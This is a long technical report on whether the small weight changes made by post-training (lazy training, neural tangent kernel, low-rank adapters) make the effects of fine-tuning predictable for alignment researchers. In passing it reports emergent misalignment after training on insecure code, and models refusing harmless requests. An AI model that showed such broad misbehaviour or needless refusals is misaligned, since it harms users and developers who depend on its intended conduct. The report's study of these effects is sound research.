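# Small Parameter Changes in Fine-Tuning and Whether They Make Post-Training Easier to Theorize

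## What post-training changes and the argument from small changes

Post-training is the training a language model gets after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. It turns a system that continues documents into one that answers questions, follows instructions and works through problems. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, and by several measures it changes the numbers inside the model very little. This might make its effects easier to explain mathematically, because the consequences of a small change from a known starting point may be simple enough to calculate. The evidence for this is mixed, and much depends on what "small" means.

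### Weights, gradients and the stages of training

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its weights, billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers mostly stored in large matrices, determine what it computes. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the training goal. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. If raising one weight by 0.001 would raise the loss by 0.002, its entry in the gradient is 2, and the training algorithm lowers that weight a little. The algorithm adjusts all the weights this way at once, then computes a new gradient and repeats.

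The pretraining loss depends on how much probability the model gives to the actual next token, over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a course on post-training, compares a pretrained model with a version of the same model after post-training. When prompted with "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B answers George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. The post-trained version, Tülu 3 405B, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

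Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example outputs. One of Lambert's examples pairs a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish with a three-line poem. Training raises the probability of each token of that poem, given the request and the tokens before it. The loss has the same form as in pretraining, except that it counts only the answer's tokens.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example answers, because the model writes its own and an automatic check scores them. In experiments for *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines had a model write 32 answers to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems and rewarded correct answers. The algorithm made answers that scored above the average for their problem more likely and the others less likely. Such training is on-policy, meaning that the current model writes the training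 text.

Developers chain these stages together. The recipe in Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, an account of an open model by its developers, starts with SFT, continues with training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finishes with RLVR. Lambert reports that the reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3.1 took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, and that scores were still rising when it stopped. In this report, the base model is the model just before the stage under discussion, and θ0 is its weights. The update, Δθ, is the weights after that stage minus θ0. The base model for RLVR in the Olmo recipe has therefore already been through two rounds of post-training.

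### Predicting behavior and predicting a training curve

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, can test a model on only some of the prompts users will give it. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, which shape the structures inside the model, which in turn determine its behavior. It concludes that safety depends on understanding this whole chain. *SLT for AI safety* adds the question of how the algorithms a model has learned carry over to inputs unlike its training data.

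Intuition is unreliable for that last step. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, describes a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states. It also discusses training on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment (broadly harmful behavior after training on a narrow set of bad examples). This broad effect disappears if developers rewrite the user's request to ask for insecure code, even though the code in the training data stays the same.

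A theory that forecasts the training curve, the plot of loss or reward against training steps, would not settle such cases. Training curves can be very regular. Lambert notes that performance rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used for reinforcement learning. But a curve averages over many inputs, usually ones that resemble the training data, so it doesn't show how the model behaves on a particular input.

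*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) perturbed a model's weights by 0.00001 partway through pretraining, then trained the original and the altered copy side by side. After 200 steps, their losses on held-out text were still close, but their most probable next tokens differed in 35.7% of cases and their benchmark answers in 16.2%. The perturbation came at a sensitive moment, and such moments cluster in identifiable windows, so these figures are not typical of all training. They still show that nearly equal losses are weak evidence of equal behavior. The same caution applies to some of the best evidence about small updates, because Thinking Machines used loss to compare small and large updates in supervised fine-tuning.

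Long pipelines should make behavior even harder to predict, because each stage builds on the results of the earlier ones. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) gives a formula for this. Let d be a small change that one training step leaves in the weights, or in the running averages of past gradients that many training algorithms keep. Let λ be the sensitivity of the final model's behavior to a change at that point. The step's contribution to the final behavior is the inner product ⟨λ, d⟩, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. Since λ depends on all the training still to come, the same stored change can push the final behavior up, push it down or have no effect. The paper studies only the subliminal transfer of traits, so applying its result to a whole commercial pipeline is an inference. If the inference holds, a test at the end of SFT could mislead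 developers about how the model will behave after RLVR. On-policy training adds another complication, because an early difference in the model's outputs becomes a difference in its later training data.

### The argument in four premises

The case that small updates make post-training easier to theorize needs four premises:

1. Post-training moves the model a small way from a known base model.
2. When the move is small, the change in behavior is a simple function of the update.
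3. Researchers can compute or bound that function before training ends.
4. The prediction covers the behavior that matters, including behavior on unfamiliar inputs.

No alignment writer appears to have argued for all four together. The argument combines separate results from learning theory and training experiments. The most similar view in alignment writing is what Marks and colleagues call post-training as elicitation, the view that post-training mostly draws out abilities the model already has. Lambert holds a version of it. If it is right, knowing the base model should help a great deal in predicting the final one. Marks and colleagues consider the question unsettled. In favor of the view, they cite evidence that models struggle to learn encryption schemes uncommon in pretraining data. Against it, they cite evidence that small models trained on hard chess puzzles learn the skill from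 scratch. They also expect much larger post-training runs to make models less like their base models.

Elicitation, though, is a claim about abilities rather than weights, so the size of an update may not show whether training drew out an old ability or created a new one. Marks and colleagues predict the effect of training by asking what sort of character would give the answers in the training data, without considering the size of Δθ. An earlier essay, *DL models are secretly linear* (2023), argued that near-linear networks would be easy to control, but it was about the representations inside a network, not how its outputs respond to a change in weights.

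It is plausible that post-training changes the model only a little, because it uses so little data relative to the size of the model. Thinking Machines says it seems wasteful to use a terabit of weights to record what a model learned from a gigabit or a megabit of data. The starting point is also known, since researchers can run the base model and measure its gradients before they train it further, whereas pretraining starts from random numbers that hold no information about language. But "small" usually describes the change in a single stage. Several small changes in the same direction add up to a large one, so an approximation that is accurate near the first base model may fail by the third stage.

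The link from a small move to a simple change in behavior comes from calculus. Write f(x; θ) for one of the model's outputs on input x, for instance the score it gives to a certain next token. Then for a small enough update

f(x; θ0 + Δθ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + ⟨∇f(x; θ0), Δθ⟩,

where ∇f(x; θ0) lists how sensitive that output is to each weight. The right-hand side is the linearized model. In it, doubling the update doubles the effect, and the effects of two updates simply add. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, bound the error: averaged over inputs, the squared gap between the real and the linearized model is at most β²/3 times the fourth power of the length of Δθ, where β measures how quickly the gradients change as the weights move. Halving the length of the update therefore cuts this ceiling by a factor of 16, while the squared effect that the linearized model predicts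 falls only by a factor of 4.

Experiments have to establish how small a change must be for the linear approximation to hold. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) took 100 test items, moved the weights in one layer of Qwen3-4B-Instruct along the gradient for each, and compared the actual change in the target word's score with the linear prediction. They agreed well for small and moderate steps but diverged for very large ones. Each test was a single edit to one layer, which is a much easier case than thousands of training steps. For whole fine-tuning runs, *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) found on 14 language tasks that the linear approximation often, but not always, held when the task came with a suitable prompt.

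Even a perfect linear formula can't forecast the result of fine-tuning on its own, because it takes Δθ as an input, and Δθ exists only once training is over. Forecasting also requires a way to calculate the update from the training data. This is possible in the lazy regime, where the linearized model stays accurate and the gradients barely change. There, the update is a weighted sum of the base model's gradients on the training examples. Its effect on a new input depends on how similar that input's gradient is to theirs, a similarity called the neural tangent kernel. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2025) shows that fine-tuning becomes equivalent to learning with this kernel when training explicitly penalizes distance from the pretrained weights. Proving a bound requires less, since it only has to limit the error, not predict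 the outputs. Methods that start from the training examples are hard to apply to RLVR, because the model generates those examples during training.

Coverage of unfamiliar inputs is the most demanding part of the argument, and a small update does not guarantee it. Awasthi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, even a very large model whose weights hardly move cannot absorb a few local edits without changing elsewhere. Their theorem concerns fine-tuning on a few examples with a squared-error loss in the lazy regime. If the directions in weight space that fit those examples also affect outputs on other inputs, spillover (unintended changes in outputs) cannot fall below a certain level. Side effects can therefore occur even when the update is small and the linear formula is accurate. This logical point is general, although their experiments use linear and simple non-linear models,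 not large language models. In principle, one can use the formula to predict side effects on any input whose gradient one can compute, but only if someone thinks to check that input.

### Five senses of "small"

Researchers call an update small on at least five different grounds.

- Distance is the length of the update: the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights.
- Rank is the number of independent directions in the update to one weight matrix, ΔW, so that a rank-1 update is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.
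- Sparsity is the fraction of stored weights that are the same before and after training, and a higher fraction means a smaller update.
- Description length is the number of bits needed to write the update down for someone who already has the base model.
- Change in outputs is how far the new model's output probabilities are from the base model's on some chosen set of inputs, usually measured by KL divergence (the average log-ratio of the new probabilities to the old, over outputs sampled from the new model).

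These measures can disagree even for a 2-by-2 weight matrix. The table gives three possible updates to such a matrix, with semicolons separating the matrix's rows. The last two columns give the change in the matrix's output for two inputs.

| Update ΔW | Weights unchanged | Rank | Distance | Change on input (1, 1) | Change on input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.01, 0; 0, 0.01] | 2 of 4 | 2 | 0.014 | (0.01, 0.01) | (0.01, −0.01) |
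| [0.01, 0.01; 0.01, 0.01] | 0 of 4 | 1 | 0.02 | (0.02, 0.02) | (0, 0) |
| [5, 0; 0, 0] | 3 of 4 | 1 | 5 | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |

The top update leaves half the weights unchanged but has the highest possible rank. The middle update has the lowest rank a non-zero update can have, yet it changes every weight, and a test using only the input (1, −1) would not detect it. The bottom update is small when measured by rank or by the number of weights changed, but enormous when measured by distance. The contrast between sparsity and rank is greater in larger matrices. Changing every entry on the diagonal of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix leaves 99.98% of the weights unchanged, but the update still has full rank. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in real updates, where reinforcement learning left most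 weights effectively unchanged while the updates were nearly full-rank.

Each measure of an update's size supports a different kind of theory. The error bound for the linearized model depends on distance. Multiplying an update by a thousand changes neither its rank nor its sparsity, so a low-rank or sparse update isn't necessarily small in distance. Description length is relevant to how much a model can have learned from its data. Many updates could be tiny by that measure, since *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* finds that adapting a pretrained model to a task often takes only a few kilobytes of information.

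However, an update that takes only a few bytes to describe can greatly change a model's behavior. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes splitting the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple components, picking one related to German, and training only the single number that scales it. The model's predictions of German text became no better than uniform guessing over all tokens, while its English suffered far less. This change to the weights is about as short and as low in rank as an update can be, but the one number doesn't reflect all the information that went into the edit, because choosing the component had already drawn on German text.

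## The lazy regime and the neural tangent kernel

Of the five measures, distance has the most developed theory. The linearized model holds only if the distance is small enough, and how small depends on the model's curvature, the scale of its outputs and the direction in which training moves the parameters.

### From a Taylor expansion to a kernel

A Taylor expansion describes a function near a point by its value, slope and curvature there. For a model's output, as a function of the weights, it reads

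f(x; θ0 + Δθ) = f(x; θ0) + ⟨∇f(x; θ0), Δθ⟩ + ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ + …

where H, the Hessian, records how quickly each entry of the gradient changes as each weight moves. The linearized model is the first two terms. It is linear only in the weights. The gradient ∇f(x; θ0) can still depend on the input x in a very complicated way.

The model f = θ1·θ2·x has two weights, and its gradient with respect to them is (θ2·x, θ1·x). If both weights start at 1, the output is x and the gradient is (x, x). Raising each weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.0201x, because 1.01 × 1.01 = 1.0201. The linearized model predicts an increase of 0.02x, an error of about 0.5% of the true change. Raising each weight by 1 instead raises the output by 3x, from x to 4x. The linearized model predicts an increase of 2x, an error of about 33% of the true change.

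The error also depends on the direction of the change. Raising θ1 alone by 1 doubles the output, exactly as the linearized model predicts, because all the curvature in this model comes from changing both weights together. Raising θ1 by 0.01 and lowering θ2 by 0.01 is a much smaller change, but it lowers the output by 0.0001x, whereas the linearized model predicts no change.

Now suppose the update comes from one training step on an input x′. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is χ∇f(x′; θ0), where χ is the rate at which the loss rises as the output on x′ rises. Gradient descent therefore moves the weights by Δθ = −ηχ∇f(x′; θ0), where η is the learning rate, a number that sets the size of the step. Putting this Δθ into the linearized model gives the effect of the step on any other input x:

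f(x; θ0 + Δθ) − f(x; θ0) ≈ −ηχ⟨∇f(x; θ0), ∇f(x′; θ0)⟩.

The inner product on the right is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), written K(x, x′). It is large when the outputs on x and x′ are sensitive to the same weights in the same direction, so training on one input also changes the output on the other. If it is zero, training on x′ does not change the output on x to first order.

In the two-weight model, K(x, x′) is 2xx′ at the start. Suppose the target output for the input 1 is 1.1, the loss is half the squared error, and η is 0.1. Then χ is −0.1, each weight rises by 0.01, and the kernel predicts that the output for the input 3 will rise by 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06. It actually rises by 0.0603.

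### Why a fixed kernel makes training solvable

As the weights change over many steps, the gradients and the kernel change too. The kernel of the two-weight model is (θ1² + θ2²)xx′, so it grows from 2xx′ to about 2.04xx′ when both weights rise from 1 to 1.01, and to 8xx′ when both rise from 1 to 2. In the lazy regime, the kernel stays close to its value at θ0, which makes the whole training run tractable.

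With a squared-error loss, very small steps and a fixed kernel, the model's errors on its n training examples obey a linear differential equation. Write K for the n-by-n table of kernel values between training inputs and e(t) for the list of errors at time t. Then, up to a constant that sets the speed,

e(t) = exp(−tK)·e(0).

Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the training set, and training shrinks each pattern exponentially, at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. The end point is also a formula. On a new input x, the fully trained model outputs

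f(x; θ0) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f0),

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training input, y lists the targets, and f0 lists the base model's outputs on the training inputs. (K has an inverse as long as no training example's gradient is a combination of the others'.) The trained model gives the base model's answer plus a weighted sum of the corrections that the training examples called for. Statisticians call this kernel regression. Every term in the formula comes from the base model and the training data, so it meets the demand for a prediction before training ends.

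This forecast can be correct even if the kernel changes during training. Suppose we train the two-weight model until it outputs 4 on the input 1. The formula predicts an output of 3 + (6/2) × 3 = 12 on the input 3, and the trained model does output 12, even though its kernel has quadrupled. The forecast depends on the kernel only through the ratios between its values, which never change in this model. The forecast would fail if the kernel changed shape, so that some pairs of inputs became more similar and others less.

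Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the kernel and proved that it stays constant during training in the idealized case of a fully connected network with random initial weights and infinitely wide layers. As the layers widen, training changes the activity of each hidden unit less, but the combined effect of these changes remains large enough for the network to learn. In their experiment, 200 training steps visibly inflated the kernel of a network 500 units wide but hardly changed that of a network 10,000 units wide.

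They also calculated the kernel's leading patterns for 512 images of handwritten digits. The top three had eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. Errors that follow the first pattern, which is close to a constant shift in every output, would therefore shrink about 42 times as fast as errors that follow the second. A fixed kernel thus also predicts what the model learns first. This matters for post-training because developers often stop long before the model fits its data perfectly.

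Language models differ from this ideal in their loss, which is usually the negative log-probability of the right token. No closed formula gives the end point for that loss, but the linearized problem is still convex, so it has no false minima and a computer can solve it reliably. A bigger difference is that post-training starts with pretrained weights and a network of finite width, and the proof by Jacot and colleagues covers neither condition.

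### Curvature, output scale and distance

Infinite width turns out to be incidental. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any model can train lazily, whatever its size, if its outputs have a large enough scale. They compared two effects of a single training step: the relative fall in the loss and the relative change in the gradients of the outputs. Training is lazy when the loss falls substantially while the gradients hardly change. For a squared-error loss, this is guaranteed when

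κ = (distance from the outputs to the targets) × (size of the curvature) ÷ (size of the gradient)²

is much smaller than 1. A large gradient helps because a small move in the weights then suffices to reach the target. For the two-weight model on the input 1, the squared gradient is 2 and the curvature is 1, so κ is half the distance to the target. It is 0.05 for a target of 1.1 and 1.5 for a target of 4.

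We can see the effect of scale by subtracting the starting output from the two-weight model and multiplying the result by α, which gives α(θ1·θ2 − 1)x. Suppose training has to raise the output on the input 1 by 3, which is the same change in behavior whatever α is. If α is 1, each weight must rise by 1, and the linearized model underestimates the change by a third. If α is 100, each weight must rise by only about 0.015, and the linearized model underestimates the change by 0.7%.

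A small percentage change in the weights during post-training is therefore incomplete evidence of linearity. Over the same distance, a model with large gradients and little curvature can stay close to linear while another becomes far from linear. κ suggests why fine-tuning might be lazy when pretraining is not, since a pretrained model often starts close to its targets. It also suggests that training a model to do something it can't yet do at all would push it out of the lazy regime, because the targets are further away. But a small κ is only a sufficient condition for lazy training, which can also occur when κ is large.

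Longer training also weakens the guarantee that the linearized model stays close to the real one. For the squared-error loss, Chizat and colleagues' bound on the gap between the two grows with the square of the number of steps, though the true gap may be much smaller.

Lazy training can also make networks less accurate. Chizat and colleagues trained image classifiers from random weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and raised α until the networks were effectively linear. A wide version of the ResNet architecture reached 91.0% accuracy on test images with ordinary training and 56.7% in the lazy regime. A wide VGG-11 network fell from 89.7% to 61.7%. The lazy networks did worse than simple linear methods with fixed features, which scored 82.3% and 84.2%, and they didn't fit their training images well either. Networks that succeed at such tasks evidently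 do so by changing their internal features, which a linearized model can't do.

This is strong evidence that the lazy regime does not describe training from scratch. It could still describe post-training, because the base model learned useful features in pretraining and the kernel inherits them.

### Early tests on fine-tuned models

The first encouraging evidence came from computer vision. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) took pretrained image networks, computed the kernel from their gradients and ran kernel regression in place of fine-tuning. According to Malladi and colleagues, the accuracy came within 6 percentage points of fine-tuning on several image recognition tasks. This shows that the base model's gradients contain most of what those tasks need, but not that fine-tuning itself behaves like kernel regression, since two methods can reach similar accuracy in different ways.

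Malladi and colleagues tested both questions on language models in 2023. They defined kernel behavior by two conditions. "Linearization" requires each training step to change the output by roughly the amount the gradient predicts. "Fixed features" requires the gradients to stay roughly as they were before training. These conditions are independent. For example, if the two-weight model goes from (1, 1) to (2, 2) in a thousand equal steps, the linear prediction for each step is almost exact, but the gradient has doubled by the end.

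The standard kernel describes plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with Adam, an algorithm that rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients. Early in training, with a small learning rate, Adam behaves much like a simpler rule that moves every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Malladi and colleagues derived the matching kernel,

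K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; θ0), sign(∇f(x′; θ0))⟩.

This kernel isn't symmetric. In the two-weight model it equals 2x for every positive x′, so a training example with a tiny gradient moves the weights as far as one with a huge gradient. The derivation covers only the early part of training. Malladi and colleagues cite Littwin and Yang (2023), who found that no kernel can describe Adam in general, including late in training, when each step uses a large batch of examples.

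Their main theorem applies to tasks they call natural. A task is natural if a pretrained model, given a suitable prompt, gets closer to solving it as the model's width grows, so that an infinitely wide model would need no correction. Under technical conditions on the network, fine-tuning on such a task with the prompt satisfies both linearization and fixed features as the width goes to infinity. In effect, the theorem formalizes the idea that a model needs only a small change to do what it can almost do already. It therefore fits the elicitation view of post-training well, but is much less useful when training is meant to add an ability.

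The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per label. The tasks ranged from judging the sentiment of film reviews to deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each prompt turned the task into a blank to fill, such as "It was ___" after a review, with "great" and "terrible" as the possible answers. Kernel regression consistently reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. On 8 of those 12, fine-tuning also showed kernel behavior.

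The table gives test accuracy for some of the tasks, with 64 examples per label and plain gradient descent.

| Task | Text around the blank | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | "It was ___." | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Sentiment (MR) | "It was ___." | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| News topic (AG News) | "This article is about ___ news." | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | "? ___," between the sentences | 77.3% | 65.5% |
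| Type of question (TREC) | "___:" before the question | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The kernel did worst where the prompt was poor. The TREC prompt adds only a colon, which barely indicates what belongs in the blank. In the SNLI prompt, one possible answer, "Maybe", makes the sentence ungrammatical. The researchers also removed the prompt and attached a new output layer to the model, a common way of fine-tuning such models at the time. The kernel then trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 points on tasks where it had trailed by only 3 with a prompt.

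AG News is an exception, because the kernel solved the task but fine-tuning with Adam didn't behave as the kernel predicts. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would have been enough, but the learning rate that gave the best accuracy was larger and produced more complicated training. If so, whether fine-tuning is lazy depends on the settings of each run, and developers who tune those settings for performance may leave the lazy regime without noticing.

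The criterion for linearization was also lenient, since the linearized model only had to recover half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues chose this threshold by hand and advised readers to look at the underlying data. Classification also tolerates inaccurate scores, because a model picks the right label whenever that label scores highest. Eight successes out of 14 under these conditions make the kernel view plausible for easy, well-prompted tasks, but they can't support a general law of fine-tuning.

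### Holding the weights near the base model

Motivated by these mixed results, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used their distance penalty to make fine-tuning closer to linear. The penalty is λ/2 times the squared distance, so a larger λ pulls the weights back harder. It applies only when pulling them back would not raise the training loss.

In their theorems, the bound on the distance moved keeps growing with training time t unless the penalty is included, in which case the bound is proportional to (1 − e^(−λt))/λ, which levels off at 1/λ. The bound on the gap between the real and linearized outputs grows more slowly with the penalty than without it, but still roughly in proportion to training time, so the guarantee weakens over a long run. The proofs assume a squared-error loss and plain gradient descent.

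Rahimi Afzal and colleagues again used RoBERTa-base, this time with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and the usual log-probability loss. They trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), which add the product of two thin trainable matrices to each frozen weight matrix. On the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, raising λ from 0 to 10 cut the distance moved from 0.96 to 0.35 and the gap from the linearized model from 1.47 to 1.12, while accuracy stayed at about 79.6%. At λ = 50, accuracy dropped to 74.6%.

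Sentiment classification on SST-2 gave a less tidy picture:

| Penalty λ | Distance moved | Gap between real and linearized outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.519 | 2.791 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.589 | 3.397 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.520 | 3.217 | 92.8% |
| 5 | 0.369 | 2.635 | 91.5% |
| 10 | 0.336 | 2.303 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.292 | 1.712 | 89.3% |

Going from no penalty to λ = 1 reduced the distance the weights moved by almost 80% but widened the gap by 15%, so the model became less linear. Each row is a snapshot from one point in training, so the exact figures may not mean much, but they suggest that distance alone is not a reliable guide to linearity. Part of the curvature may come from the adapters, which multiply two trainable matrices, just as the example model multiplies two trainable weights.

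The penalty is practical, since moderate values barely reduce accuracy on either task. But adding it changes the training to fit the theory. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that their analysis applies only to the penalized version, not to ordinary fine-tuning.

They also used the kernel to forecast which datasets would end with lower accuracy. From 32 training examples, they computed the kernel's condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest after adding a small constant to both. A high condition number means that training corrects some patterns of error far more slowly than others. When they trained the same part of the network on four datasets, those with higher condition numbers generally ended with lower accuracy. The predicted ranking was exactly right for three of the four choices of which matrices to train. On the largest dataset, computing the kernel took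 245 seconds and fine-tuning took 46,096 seconds.

The forecast takes little compute, but it is coarse. The four datasets differ greatly in difficulty, and with only four, the forecast could easily rank them correctly by luck. Within the Yelp dataset of business reviews, the condition number varied from 39 to 4,167 depending on which matrices were trainable, while accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%. Average accuracy, like a training curve, does not determine the model's behavior on a particular prompt.

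### One step at a time

A weaker use of the kernel avoids the lazy regime altogether. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break the effect of fine-tuning down step by step and follow how the influence of each training example builds up across the model's possible responses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies their method to models that refuse harmless requests, writes the effect of one step on the log-probabilities for another prompt x as

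Δ log π(x) ≈ −η · A(x) · K(x, x′) · G(x′, y).

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw scores for each token on the training prompt x′. For supervised fine-tuning, it is the model's current probabilities minus the target y. K determines how that correction changes the scores on x. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities, given that the probabilities must sum to 1. The error term shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

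Researchers instead recompute K from the current weights at every step, so it doesn't have to stay fixed. In the two-weight model, a thousand equal steps from (1, 1) to (2, 2) raise the output on the input 1 by 3. The linear predictions for the individual steps add up to 2.999, while a single linear prediction from the starting weights gives 2. The step-by-step method is accurate, and researchers can use it to explain a run or spot a problem with the next step. They can't use it to forecast the end of a run from the beginning, because it needs the weights at each step.

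The neural tangent kernel has helped explain some effects of fine-tuning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one. When the answers don't come from the current model, running DPO for too long can make even the preferred answers less likely. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* attributes this to a "squeezing effect".

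A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and a gradient step lowers the score of the third. The step also raises the other two scores, each in proportion to its token's current probability. With a step size of 1 on the scores, the probabilities become about 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The second token loses more than half its probability, even though its score rises, because the first token's score rises ten times as much. DPO also pushes the preferred answer up, so the result depends on which push is stronger. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies the same decomposition to models that handle both images and text. It traces the squeezing to "easy negatives", where the loss is small but the gradient that pushes the rejected answer down stays disproportionately large.

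Ren and Sutherland hypothesize a similar explanation for a kind of hallucination in which a model answers one training question with facts from the answer to another. In kernel terms, the two questions would have similar gradients, so training on the answer to one would also make that answer more likely as a response to the other.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the method to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards answers for scoring above their group's average. It also defines a score for identifying, before the weights change, which tokens would do harm if trained on.

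*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) uses the decomposition to explain why reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied. Tomihari split the kernel into two parts. The first measures the similarity of the network's internal vectors just before the output layer. The second depends on the gradients of those vectors and on the output layer itself. If the vectors never point in opposing directions, then through the first part, in every context, rewarding a token raises its log-probability more than any other token's. The rewarded token is usually one the model already favored, since the model produced it, so the update strengthens that preference.

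The internal vectors of real models tend to be aligned. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the average similarity between samples was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, and even the lowest values were positive. The analysis also implied that the output layer should adapt early, so Tomihari tried training that layer alone before the rest of the network, and the later reinforcement learning made faster progress. The kernel's predictions therefore had modest success on models some 20 times larger than RoBERTa-base. Tomihari argues that the error in each step is negligible because learning rates are small and training algorithms limit the size of the gradient. This is reasonable for a single step, but it doesn't show how far the kernel drifts over a run.

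If the kernel's shape stayed stable while its overall size changed, the step-by-step account could become a forecast, as it would for the two-weight model. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that Ren and Sutherland found support for a similar condition, in which the relative influence of one training example on other inputs stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. This condition is weaker than a fixed kernel and much more plausible for real runs. It could be enough to predict which outputs will rise or fall, though perhaps not by how much.

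### Large generative models and long runs

None of these studies compares the linearized model with the real one over a full post-training run of a large generative model. Malladi and colleagues and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues measured linearity on a 125-million-parameter classifier. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also tested two small generative models, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, but only to compare condition numbers with accuracy. The work on models with around 3 billion parameters analyzes single steps.

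One obstacle is the size of the kernel. A classifier with two labels has two outputs, whereas a generative model has one for every token in its vocabulary, at every position in the text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the full kernel between two positions has 10 billion entries. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* considers only the first token of each response, and even then uses an approximation to avoid running out of memory.

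However, checking linearity after a run is much easier than forecasting with the kernel. Once Δθ is known, the linear prediction for an input needs only the slope of the output along Δθ. Standard software can calculate this slope with a small multiple of the computation needed to run the model on the input. A laboratory that keeps its weights from before and after each stage could therefore test the linearized model on thousands of prompts, including some unrelated to the training data.

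Larger base models should start closer to their targets on more tasks, which favors laziness. Long training counts against it, because the known error bounds grow with training time and the kernel for Adam is valid only early on. A 28-day reinforcement learning run, like the one for Olmo 3.1, involves far more training than fine-tuning on a few dozen examples per label. However, theorists have derived a lazy-regime result for RLVR under separate assumptions.

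The linearized model also has to be more accurate for generated text. Suppose it chose the same next token as the real model 99% of the time, with independent errors. Only about 37% of its 100-token answers would then match the real model's exactly, and almost none of its 1,000-token answers would. Many of the mismatches would be harmless rewordings, but one changed token early in a chain of reasoning can lead to a different conclusion. A useful test would therefore compare the two models' behavior, such as whether they refuse a request or reach the same final answer, as well as the probabilities they assign.

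## Low-rank adapters and how few parameters suffice

Post-training often works well even when the update to each weight matrix has rank one. Much of the evidence about rank comes from generative models with billions of weights, unlike the evidence about linearity.

### How a low-rank adapter works

A rank-1 update has the form ΔW = baᵀ, where b is a column of numbers and aᵀ is a row. An update of rank r is a sum of r such products. For an input vector x, the rank-1 update adds b(aᵀx) to the layer's output, which is b multiplied by the number aᵀx. That number measures how far x points along a, so the update doesn't change the output when x is at right angles to a.

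LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, fixes the highest possible rank, r, in advance. It replaces a weight matrix W0 with

W0 + (α/r)BA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows and α is a constant. Training changes only A and B. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 1, B and A have 4,096 entries each, so the adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers, or 0.05% of the total. At rank 16 it has 131,072, which is still under 1%.

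B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the base model before the first step. This also makes training slightly non-linear, because changing A does nothing while B is zero, and A's influence grows only as B grows. Thinking Machines compares this to a learning rate that rises during the run.

### Where the idea came from

LoRA grew out of research on how many trainable parameters fine-tuning needs. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) trained only a short vector z of d numbers. They set the model's weights to θ0 + Pz, where θ0 is the pretrained weights and P is a fixed random map from z to a change in all the weights. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning, which trains every weight.

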